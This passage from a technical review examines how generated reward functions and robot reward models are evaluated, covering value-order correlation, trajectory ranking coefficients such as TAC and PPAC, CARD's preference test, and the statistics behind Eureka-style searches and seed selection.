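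The average also treats all one-grade errors alike. A model that confuses 1 with 2 half the time has the same error as one that confuses 4 with 5 equally often, but only the second gives full marks to near misses.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's error predicts how well policies trained on it perform. In three simulated tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and final policy performance was 0.83. The reward models were the untrained base model and versions saved at different stages of training, so they ranged from poor to good versions of one model. Differences in accuracy between finished models may be less predictive. On a real robot arm, policies trained with RoboReward 8B succeeded in 50% and 80% of 20 trials on two tasks, compared with 10% and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75% and 90% with a human giving the rewards.

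A different measure avoids fixed grades. In Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), *RoboValue*, success accuracy is the share of pairs, each made of one successful and one failed episode of the same task, in which the success has the higher final score. This is the area under the ROC curve, except that ties earn nothing instead of half a point. Some of the scores, multiplied by 100, are:

| Model | Success accuracy | Correct instruction preferred |
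|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 | 46.72 |
| Flora | 89.95 | 69.52 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, shown one demonstration | 86.36 | 1.23 |
| LIV | 54.44 | 6.17 |
| RoboReward 8B | 31.31 | 12.81 |

LIV, the embedding reward in this group, scores the similarity between image and text. Its result, 54.44, is barely above the 50 that random scores would achieve. RoboReward's result is below chance, probably more because success accuracy counts ties as errors than because the model ranks pairs badly. It has only five grades, so a success and a failure often receive the same one. For example, a model that ranked 31% of pairs correctly, ranked 9% incorrectly and tied on 60% would have a success accuracy of 31 but an ordinary area under the curve of 0.61, which counts each tie as half correct.

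The last column shows results from a test that changes the instruction. Liu and colleagues took videos of successes and wrote four false instructions for each, altering the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A model passes if its score rises more over the video under the true instruction than under any of the false ones. Robo-Dopamine separates successes from failures well but fails this test almost completely, and more than half of its comparisons in each of the four categories are ties. It was also given a demonstration for comparison, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its scores depend more on the demonstration than on the instruction. An evaluator who labels only attempts at a single instruction would miss this problem.

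Natural failures can also look like successes. Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots and picked out failures in which the robot made the right motion without the intended effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper, or put an object in the wrong place. They counted how many of these failures had a final score at or above the median for completed attempts at the same task. This amounts to setting the success threshold where recall is one half and counting the false positives. Few failures reached the median under Flora or GPT-6.1 Sol, but half or more did under another reward model, VLAC-Cut.

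They also recorded whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task, and about a third of the videos show only part of what is needed. None of the models they tested can indicate when the decisive evidence is missing. Labels should therefore describe what happened and note separately whether the reward's camera shows it, so that model errors can be distinguished from errors caused by a badly placed camera.

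### Correlating predicted progress with time

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced *value-order correlation* (VOC), a popular measure that avoids the work of labelling. VOC is the rank correlation between the progress a model predicts for each frame of an expert video and the frame's position in time. An expert gets steadily closer to the goal, so a good model's predictions should rise throughout the video, giving a VOC near 1. The measure needs only videos of successes, which are plentiful. *TOPReward* (2026), which reads progress from the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete, describes VOC as standard practice.

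Papers also use VOC to compare reward quality. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) reports a VOC of 0.97 for its own reward on the goal "Lock the window", against 0.69 for Robo-Dopamine, and concludes that its signal has higher quality.

However, VOC measures how consistently scores rise over time. A program that ignores the video and returns the elapsed time has a VOC of 1. On a 30-frame video in which the task is complete only in the last frame, a correct success indicator has a VOC of 0.31. A model can also have a VOC of 1 on both a successful and a failed attempt while giving the failure the higher final score, for example if it scores the success 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the failure 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95.

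Real models do take this shortcut. Ma, Hejna and colleagues found that vision-language models shown the frames in order tend to return steadily rising numbers regardless of the quality of the attempt. They addressed this by shuffling the frames before asking for predictions. The usual test data do not expose the problem, because both *Beyond Monotonic Progress* and *ProcVLM* compute VOC only on successful episodes, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* also excludes successes that involved a retry. Both use other measures for failures.

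Playing a video backwards is a cheap check. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes a reversed score, VROC, which is high when the predictions fall as the video runs backwards, and combines the two as

VOC-F1 = 2 × VOC × VROC / (VOC + VROC).

The formula is undefined for a predictor that always predicts progress, which is the shortcut it should catch. Such a predictor has a VOC of 1 and a VROC of −1, so the denominator is zero. Liu and colleagues play each video forwards and then backwards and average the two correlations, which gives this predictor a score of 0. The larger version of TOPReward has a VOC of 93.59 on their scale but scores 25.32 on this combined test, so its predictions tended to keep rising while the video showed the robot undoing its work.

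Liang and colleagues used real setbacks rather than reversed videos, which show events no robot will encounter, such as objects flying back into grippers. They compared each change in the predictions with labels that decrease when, for example, a robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled. In the table, ranking is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts that the final scores order correctly minus the share they order incorrectly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in detecting decreases in task completion.

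| Predictor | VOC | Ranking by final score | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| PRIMO-R1 7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

About one change in ten is a fall, so always predicting a fall would give an F1 of about 0.18. PRIMO-R1 and RoboReward score below that despite a VOC above 0.8. VLAC-Cut has the lowest VOC in the table but detects falls better than every other model except GPT-6.1 Sol. These VOC values are Pearson correlations, so they are not directly comparable with those in most other papers, which use rank correlations.

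A low VOC is also hard to interpret without looking at the video. Ma, Hejna and colleagues use VOC to find poor demonstrations, reasoning that a good model's predictions should not rise steadily when the robot fumbles. A low VOC may therefore come from either the model or the demonstration, and telling which requires a label that does not depend on time.

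## Checking a reward against ranked trajectories when no true reward is available

Many tasks have no reference reward, and few people could score every step of an attempt. But most people can watch two attempts and choose the better one, and a simulator can often detect which attempts succeeded. The evaluator can use either source to rank the attempts, then check whether their returns under the generated reward put them in the same order.

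### Counting misordered pairs

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two orderings agree. If they agree on P pairs, disagree on Q pairs and contain no ties,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Identical orderings give 1 and reversed orderings give −1. Suppose an observer ranks four equally long attempts at the cabinet task, and two generated rewards give them these returns:

| Attempt | Observer's rank | Return, reward X | Return, reward Y |
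|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens the cabinet smoothly | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| B: fumbles, then opens it | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| C: pulls it half open | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D: only touches the handle | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Four attempts make six pairs. Reward X misorders A and B, and also C and D. Reward Y places B below both C and D. Each reward gets two of the six pairs wrong, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33 for both. However, only reward Y ranks failures (C and D) above a success (B). The misordered pairs are worth listing next to the coefficient because τ doesn't show this difference.

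### Successes against failures in CARD

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, take their ordering from success alone. Their system, CARD, asks a language model for a code reward, trains a policy on it and stores 100 trajectories. The language model then revises the reward after reading a summary of the training. From then on, CARD runs a *trajectory preference evaluation* before it trains on a revised reward:

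1. Compute the revised reward along the stored trajectories, which include successes and failures.
2. Divide each trajectory's return by its number of steps.
3. Calculate how often a success scores higher than a failure.
4. If this accuracy is above 0.8, train a policy on the reward and add its trajectories to the store. If not, skip the training and send the language model the accuracy, with the details of a success and a failure.

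A training run took between half an hour and about four hours, depending on the task, so rejecting a reward saves that much time. If step 3 counts every pair of a success and a failure, the accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, computed over episodes. Reward X above would score 100% and go on to training, while Reward Y would score 50% and go back for revision.

Sun and colleagues divide by the number of steps because episodes in many of these tasks end on success, so a long failure can collect more total reward than a short success. But the agent maximises the total. For example, the faulty cabinet reward from the first section gives 0.1 for each step in contact with the handle and 1 for opening the cabinet. An arm that opens the cabinet in five steps collects 1.5, or 0.3 per step, while an arm that holds the handle for 200 steps collects 20, or 0.1 per step. The reward passes the per-step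 test, but the agent would still learn to hold the handle. An evaluator should therefore compare the discounted totals as well.

In the example Sun and colleagues give, a robot arm has to lift a cube by 0.2 metres. A revised reward gave a successful attempt of 104 steps a return of −170.08, or −1.64 per step, and a failed attempt of 200 steps a return of −33.37, or −0.17 per step. The reward failed the test on this pair because it ranked the failed attempt higher. The language model attributed the error to the penalties. It halved the weights on distance and action size, raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10, and left the weight on grasping unchanged. The returns became −85.04 for the successful attempt and −15.37 for the failed one, so the order was still wrong.

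These numbers suggest a fault in the test itself. The return of the successful attempt halved exactly, to every printed digit. That is possible only if the lifting and grasping terms contributed nothing, even though the attempt supposedly lifted the cube. CARD may have mislabelled the attempt, or it may have recomputed the reward without restoring the cube's position, which the code reads from the running simulator. Printing each component of the reward for one known success would reveal either mistake.

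A fault of this kind would also explain why a rejected reward could be good. Sun and colleagues used two revisions in their main experiments, and the reward they print as CARD's design after two revisions is the one that failed on this pair the second time. They nevertheless report that CARD matched or beat the other methods on all twelve tasks.

A reward can also pass this check without guiding the agent any better. In the lifting example, a bonus of 78 on the final step would raise the successful attempt's average reward above the failed one's but leave the reward at every other step unchanged.

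Sun and colleagues found that performance on three tasks could drop significantly when they removed the feedback from this test, so the feedback seems to help the language model write better rewards. This comparison does not measure how many of the rejected rewards would have trained a good policy. Measuring that would require training on them.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

CARD's test treats all successes as equal. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward with a person's full or partial ranking. Their metric is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which an earlier workshop paper, *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, had proposed. It uses a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

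σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The person does not have to compare every pair. Ties can lower the score of a correct reward. For example, a success indicator that gives A and B the same return, and C and D the same return, has P = 4, Q = 0 and X₀ = 2 against the person's ranking, so σ = 4 / √(6 × 4) = 0.82.

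The ranking can also include probability distributions over trajectories. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this option above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer to stay parked. One of the six pairs is in the wrong order, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Without the fourth option, the reward would rank the other three correctly and σ would be 1.

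Like EPIC, the coefficient is unaffected by harmless changes to the reward, but only under certain conditions. Shaping shifts each return by −φ(s₀), and Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under every possible shaping term if and only if both members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. They also prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the coefficient. Both results assume that trajectories never end, since adding a constant can reorder trajectories of different lengths.

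The number of trajectories also matters. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards for a small grid world on samples of different sizes, then compared the scores with those from 1,200 trajectories. Samples of 12 gave an average Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the large set, and samples of 25 gave 0.93. A tau of 0.83 means about one pair of rewards in twelve is ordered differently, so 12 trajectories are enough to separate good rewards from bad ones but may be too few to rank rewards of similar quality correctly. The samples deliberately mixed poor, middling and good behaviour from partly trained agents, and a sample of similar attempts would probably do worse.

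### Two user studies

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw a ranking of 12 trajectories from a 4 × 4 version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid described in the first section. They then chose which reward in each pair better matched the ranking.

| Information shown with the two rewards | Share of choices that gave the better policy |
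|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.65 |
| The coefficient | 0.93 |
| The coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 0.95 |

Reported mental workload also fell, from 3.19 on a seven-point scale to 1.96 with the coefficient alone and 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot. Participants also took less time, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

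The choices were easier than they appear from these figures. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger out of 200, while those trained on the better reward averaged between 29.7 and 51.8. The study therefore shows that the coefficient can identify a useless reward when the alternative works. The study also ranked trajectories by the task's own score in place of an expert's judgement, so it did not test how well the coefficient works when human judgements are inconsistent.

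*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) later tested the coefficient on a harder task with real judgements. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Every participant could see the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

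The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the groups were tiny. The group of five had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, about the largest possible for that mean, which implies that one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant's reward had worked, the group's average would have doubled.

Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards directly to agree with the expert's choices. The coefficient jumps whenever the reward's ordering of a pair flips, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)). G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two clips, and y is 1 if the expert preferred the first clip and −1 if the expert preferred the second. A larger α brings the formula closer to a count of pairs. Agents trained on the learned Lunar Lander rewards landed on the pad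 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the task's standard reward. The evaluator needs new comparisons to test a learned reward, because its coefficient on the comparisons it was fitted to is not an independent test.

### PPAC and its sequence of policies

People usually supply pairs of a good and a bad attempt, with nothing in between. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC) to fill this gap. PPAC generates a series of policies that should improve step by step from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one, then checks whether the candidate reward ranks them in that order.

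1. Collect pairs of a preferred and a rejected trajectory that begin in the same state.
2. From the preferred trajectories, estimate Q(s, a), the return for taking action a in state s and then behaving like the expert. The method searches for values that rate the expert's actions above those of a competing policy, which it keeps improving.
3. Train a first policy, π₁, to imitate the rejected trajectories.
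4. Move the policy towards the expert in small steps. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by exp(A(s, a)/α), where A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the current policy's average Q in that state, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger α gives smaller steps.
5. Keep K policies whose estimated values are roughly evenly spaced.
6. From each starting state, run every policy several times and average its return under the candidate reward.
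7. Compute the Spearman correlation between the ranking of these returns and the order in which the policies were generated, then average over the starting states.

Suppose a candidate ranks five policies correctly except that it swaps the last two. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 0, 1 and −1, and their squares sum to 2, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9.

Swapping the first two policies would also give 0.9. That might do no harm, since both are poor, but swapping the last two puts another policy above the expert's.

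Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with continuous actions. Each sequence had 5 policies in DoorKey and 20 in HalfCheetah. The candidate rewards were the true reward, a shaped version of it, two versions with a bonus for an unrelated second goal, and an uninformative reward. The table compares PPAC with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC).

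| Candidate reward | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped version | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

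PPAC separated the flawed rewards from the true one, and TAC did not. However, TAC received only comparisons between an expert and one middling policy, although Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample. PPAC could run its intermediate policies in the simulator, so a fairer comparison would give TAC trajectories from those same policies.

The scores also depended on how Wang and colleagues produced the intermediate policies. When they added noise to an imitation of the expert, the shaped reward scored 0.91 on DoorKey, higher than the true reward's 0.83. When they used policies from successive stages of adversarial imitation learning, the true reward and the small-bonus reward both scored 0.98 on HalfCheetah.

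The last row of the table is odd, because an uninformative reward should score near 0. On DoorKey, the better attempts are shorter, so a positive constant gives them lower returns and ranks every pair backwards. A constant of −1 would rank them correctly, and it is a sensible reward for a task that ends at the goal. On HalfCheetah, the random reward misordered all 50 comparisons. Independent random numbers would misorder about half of them, so this reward probably varied systematically with the agent's behaviour.

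The scores for the two bonus rewards also lack an outside check. Wang and colleagues ranked the candidates by how they had built them and did not report how well policies trained on each one performed. A small enough bonus might leave the best policy unchanged, in which case a score of 0.64 would underrate that reward.

### Testing the assumption of an optimal expert

PPAC assumes that one policy produced all the preferred trajectories and that this policy is optimal under the true reward. Wang and colleagues came close to guaranteeing this in their experiments by training the expert on the true reward until it performed well. Human comparisons rarely meet these assumptions. In a ranking of 12 attempts, for example, the sixth is preferred to the seventh but rejected in favour of the fifth, so it counts as both a preferred and a rejected trajectory.

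An invented navigation task shows how a slightly suboptimal expert can lower the PPAC of a correct reward. The shortest route takes 10 steps, the expert's route 12 and a detour 30. The rejected policy uses them 45%, 5% and 50% of the time. PPAC learns its values from the expert's choices, so it will tend to rate the expert's route highest. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the expert's route by 4 relative to the shortest route, and those of the detour by 0.1. The five policies, starting with the rejected one, then average 20.1, 12.0, 11.4, 11.8 and 11.9 steps. The average first falls as the detour disappears, then rises as the expert's route replaces the shortest one. A reward of −1 per step is exactly right for this task but has a PPAC of only 0.6, while a reward for copying the expert's route has a PPAC of 1.

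Some of the problem remains even when the expert is optimal. Some updates do not raise the true return from every state, contrary to what Wang and colleagues state. Suppose a robot can stop, for a reward of 0, or reach for a cup. If it reaches, it either grasps the cup, for a reward of 1, or knocks it over, for −1. The expert always reaches and grasps the cup. The table shows the results of the update with exact values, no discounting and α = 1.

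| Policy | Reaches for the cup | Grasps it after reaching | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (rejected) | 10% | 1% | −0.10 |
| π₂ | 23% | 7% | −0.20 |
| π₃ | 45% | 36% | −0.13 |
| π₄ | 69% | 80% | 0.42 |
| π₅ | 86% | 97% | 0.80 |

The first update makes the policy worse. Q is calculated as if the expert takes over after one action, so it gives reaching a high value before the robot has learned to grasp. The true reward ranks these policies π₂, π₃, π₁, π₄, π₅ from worst to best, which has a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with the order in which they were trained.

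An evaluator can check for both problems before scoring any reward. If the task has a success indicator, the success rate should rise along the sequence. If the task has no such indicator, people can watch a few attempts by each policy and rank them without knowing the intended order. A sequence that fails either check cannot serve as the standard.

### What the order of returns leaves open

Ranking single attempts does not determine how far apart their rewards should be. In the driving example, any penalty for crashing puts the safe trip first, staying parked second and the crash last, but the size of the penalty determines how much risk the agent will accept. With a penalty of 50, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches one in six. A person who would accept at most one crash in a thousand trips needs a penalty of 9,990. Including the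 10% gamble in the ranking only checks whether the penalty is larger than 90.

Two methods can learn different rewards from the same comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons of lap times from Gran Turismo 7 to learn a single weight in a reward, for progress along the track. Their smooth version of the coefficient gave a weight of 7.0, and the standard method for learning from preferences gave 0.5, because the methods differed in how they treated the pairs they could not fit. Policies trained on the two rewards averaged laps of 270.7 and 277.7 seconds, respectively.

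An ordering test, like a correlation, is limited by the sample of trajectories. Mirage, the maze reward with a false peak behind a wall, would probably rank a sample of direct and aimless attempts correctly, because hardly any of them would reach the peak. PPAC's policies are no better suited to finding such a flaw, since they progress from the rejected behaviour to the expert's and none of them maximises the candidate reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only for the behaviour that the supplied trajectories cover.

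A correct ordering also does not mean that an agent can learn from the reward. A success indicator passes CARD's test with 100% accuracy whenever the stored trajectories contain both successes and failures, but an untrained arm that never opens the cabinet would receive zero on every attempt. The stored successes come from policies that have at least partly learned the task, so the test compares returns that a new agent may never receive. Adding attempts from an untrained policy and checking whether the reward distinguishes among those attempts would detect this problem, but it would not show whether the differences are large enough for training to succeed.

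## Training policies and reading their success rates

The direct way to test whether an agent can learn a task from a reward is to train an agent on that reward and count how often it succeeds. Most papers on generated rewards base their main claims on this test.

### The protocol

1. Fix the learning algorithm, its settings and the number of simulation steps, and decide how many rewards the generator may try.
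2. Train policies on the generated reward, on a human-designed reward and on the sparse reward, using several random seeds for each. The seed sets the random numbers behind the policy's initial parameters and its exploratory actions.
3. Score every policy with the ground truth, whichever reward it learned from.
4. Report the mean score for each reward and the spread across seeds.

Training policies on the sparse reward shows whether the task needs a dense reward. If those policies already succeed, a generated reward that does equally well has added nothing. Training policies on the human-designed reward shows how well an expert's reward works on the same task.

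Extra test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose an evaluator trains five policies on one reward and tests each in 100 episodes. Three policies always succeed and two never do, so the success rate is 60%. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 2 percentage points, but the standard error across the five runs is 24 points.

### Eureka's search and final test

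Ma and colleagues ask GPT-4 for 16 candidate rewards at a time. They train one policy on each candidate with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and score the policy with the task's fitness function. They then add the best candidate and a summary of its training to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 more. Each search runs for five iterations, which produces 80 candidates. They run five separate searches per task, for up to 400 training runs before the final test.

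Ma and colleagues then do five new training runs with the final reward. They save ten checkpoints of the policy during each run, take the highest fitness score among the ten, and average the five maxima. They use the same number of runs and checkpoints for the human-designed and sparse rewards, but without searching for a better reward.

According to the abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the results section, however, Eureka exceeds *or matches* the human rewards on all nine tasks from the simulator's own collection and on 15 of the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract apparently includes ties.

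Ma and colleagues also checked whether the gains came simply from trying many rewards. They sampled 32 first attempts without revision and compared the best with Eureka's result after two iterations, which also uses 32 candidates. Eureka did better on both groups of tasks. When they removed the values of the individual reward components from the training summary, leaving only the fitness scores, the average score on the nine simulator tasks fell by 28.6%.

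### The human normalised score

Fitness has a different unit on each of the nine simulator tasks, which is why Ma and colleagues use the human normalised score there. Its formula is

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each term is the fitness of policies trained on that reward. Three invented cases show how the score behaves.

| Sparse | Human | Method | Score | Clipped to 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
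| 2 | 6 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.25 | 0 |

In the second case the method gains less than in the first, but its score is much higher because the human reward barely improves on the sparse one. The score is also unstable there. If the human result were 2.05 instead of 2.1, which could easily happen with five runs, the score would be 20.

Ma and colleagues clipped each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few tasks had extreme values, including the cabinet task, where the reward with the negative correlation scored 11.98. If the reported improvement is the average score over the 29 tasks minus 1, clipping reduced the cabinet task's contribution to it from 38 percentage points to 7.

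Because scores are clipped, a task can add at most 2 to the total improvement but can subtract at most 1. A method that scored 3 on half the tasks and did no better than the sparse reward on the rest, scoring 0, would average a 50% improvement, close to Eureka's 52%. In the third case above, the method beats the human reward by a wide margin and still gets 0, because the human reward did worse than the sparse one. The average is hard to interpret without the separate results for each task. For Bi-DexHands, Ma and colleagues also publish the raw success rates, which avoid these problems.

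### Text2Reward and CARD against expert rewards

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2024) makes a similar comparison without Eureka's large search. The system gives GPT-4 a compact description of the environment, sometimes adding an example of expert code for a different task, and asks it to write a dense reward. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards were comparable to or better than those trained on expert rewards, judged by success rate and learning speed. The generated rewards did better on four tasks, and in two of these, opening a cabinet door and pressing a handle, the advantage was in speed.

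Sun and colleagues' CARD system screens rewards on stored trajectories. They report results comparable to or better than those of the expert rewards on 10 of 12 tasks, and clearly better on three. Both teams trained policies with five seeds per reward.

Neither team defines "comparable". Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five seeds for each reward, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean success rate between two rewards is about ±29 points. A generated reward with a success rate of 60% could then be called comparable to an expert reward with 85%. An evaluator who wants to claim equality should state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then train enough seeds to rule out a difference that large.

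Xie and colleagues had no expert rewards for six other behaviours, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. They watched 100 attempts at each and agreed on which had succeeded. The success rates were between 94% and 100%. These figures show that the trained policies were reliable, but not how often a new training run would produce such a policy.

### Code that does not run

Language models sometimes write reward functions that crash. Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens with four systems on six tasks from each of two benchmarks, Meta-World and ManiSkill2. In one of the systems, L2R, the language model chooses and combines reward terms that a person has already programmed.

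| System | All tasks | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | 6% | 2% | 11% |
| CARD | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| Eureka | 17% | 24% | 10% |
| Text2Reward | 48% | 48% | 47% |

Text2Reward's failures often came from undefined variables or from ignoring the required template. Xie and colleagues report a much lower error rate of 10%, which fell almost to zero when they returned the error messages to the language model for correction. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4, and Sun and colleagues probably counted uncorrected first attempts.

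The difference between CARD and Eureka is too small to mean much. CARD discards code that crashes and asks again, up to ten times, until it has a working program. Its error rates on individual tasks are 0%, 25%, 40% or 57%, which match three working programs after zero, one, two or four failures. If that is how the figures arose, CARD failed in 8 of 44 queries, or 18%. The reported 12% is lower because it weights every task equally, including the eight with no failures.

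Evaluators should score a crash according to what the user would experience. If the system gets one attempt, a crash is a failed attempt and scores zero. If the system retries automatically, the evaluator should count the extra queries and record a failure only when the retries run out. Leaving crashes out can change which system looks better. Suppose system X crashes 48% of the time and its working rewards train policies that succeed 80% of the time, while system Y crashes 12% of the time and its policies succeed 60% of the time. With one attempt, X succeeds in 42% of cases and Y in 53%. With retries, X is better, and needs about two queries on average. Retries take little compute when a quick test exposes the crash before training starts.

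The quick test will miss some faults, because a reward can run correctly on one state and return an undefined value on another, for instance by dividing by a distance that reaches zero. If training fails for this reason, the run belongs in the results as a failure.

### Luck in choosing the best reward

Eureka picks the best of 16 candidates after training each one once. Part of the winner's score will be luck, because a second training run on the same reward would give a different result. If all 16 rewards were equally good and their scores followed a normal distribution, the highest score would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average. With a true success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, the winner would appear to succeed about 76% of the time, but new training runs on the same reward would average 50%.

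The expected bonus from luck grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 3.0 |

Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the best one also brings a real gain. Let τ be the standard deviation of the rewards' true success rates and σ the standard deviation between training runs on one reward. For the best of 16, the expected values are

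observed score = mean + 1.8 × √(τ² + σ²)

true success rate = mean + 1.8 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With a mean of 50% and τ and σ both 15 points, the winner scores about 88% in the search but has a true success rate of about 69%, so half of its apparent gain over the mean is luck.

Ma and colleagues were right to retrain with the final reward five times, because a single run can score well by luck. Luck can still affect the search itself, because a lucky candidate becomes the starting point for the next 16. Retraining the top four candidates with four new seeds each, before choosing between them, would take 16 training runs, as many as one more iteration.

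Two other choices in Eureka's final test may favour it. The first is to score each training run by its best result over ten checkpoints. If a policy's performance rises and falls during training, its best checkpoint can be far above its last, while a policy that improves steadily gains nothing. Ma and colleagues note that on Bi-DexHands their rewards gave less smooth training curves on average than the human rewards. The maximum is a fair measure for a user who can test every checkpoint and keep the best. A user without a success test would have to take the last one, so an evaluator should report both the best and the last result.

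The second choice is to report the best of the five searches, which Ma and colleagues say they did in all but one experiment. They do not explain how they picked the best search. If they compared each reward's average over its five new runs, they used the same runs to choose the reward and to measure its success. With a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, each average has a standard error of 6.7 points, and the best of five equally good rewards would gain about 8 points by luck. The human reward was a single candidate, so it did not get this advantage.

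### A direct measurement from 2025

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, measured how much performance changes with new seeds. They used one fixed seed for every training run in the search, then trained again on the final reward with that seed and four new ones. They repeated the search ten times each for Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt.

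LEARN-Opt normally chooses among candidates without a ground truth, using performance measures that a language model writes from the task description. The table below shows a variant that uses the ground truth to choose, as Eureka does. The generated-reward columns are averages over the ten searches.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Generated, search seed | Generated, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
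| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 8.12 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.33 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

All four results are worse with new seeds. On three tasks, the generated rewards beat the original on the search seed but did worse than it on the new seeds, although the differences were tiny for the ant on the new seeds and for the cabinet on the search seed.

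Cardenoso and Caarls point out that this matters only for some purposes. A user who wants one working policy can keep the one from the search, even if its reward would train another policy badly, but a user who wants to reuse the reward needs the results from new seeds.

Eureka's rewards, by contrast, did worse on the search seed than on the new seeds for three of five tasks. Selection would make results on the search seed look better, not worse. Perhaps training did not repeat exactly even with the same seed, or the search scored candidates differently from the final test.

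The result also depends heavily on whether the average or the maximum is reported. With new seeds, the average reward from either Eureka or LEARN-Opt did worse than the original reward on all five tasks, while the best of ten did better on four. But Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of ten by its score on those same seeds, so that figure again includes some luck. A further set of seeds would be needed to confirm it.

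The results for Eureka also differ sharply from those that Ma and colleagues published. In the cabinet task, policies trained with its rewards kept the drawer open for only 7% of steps on average, compared with 36% for the original reward. This version of Eureka used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, with 8 candidates per iteration instead of 16. Cardenoso and Caarls also name A2C, not PPO, as the learning algorithm. They attribute the failure to a gap between the stated objective and the source code that Eureka reads, which may refer to the mismatch between door and drawer. A success rate for Eureka is therefore hard to interpret unless the language model, number of candidates and simulator are also reported.

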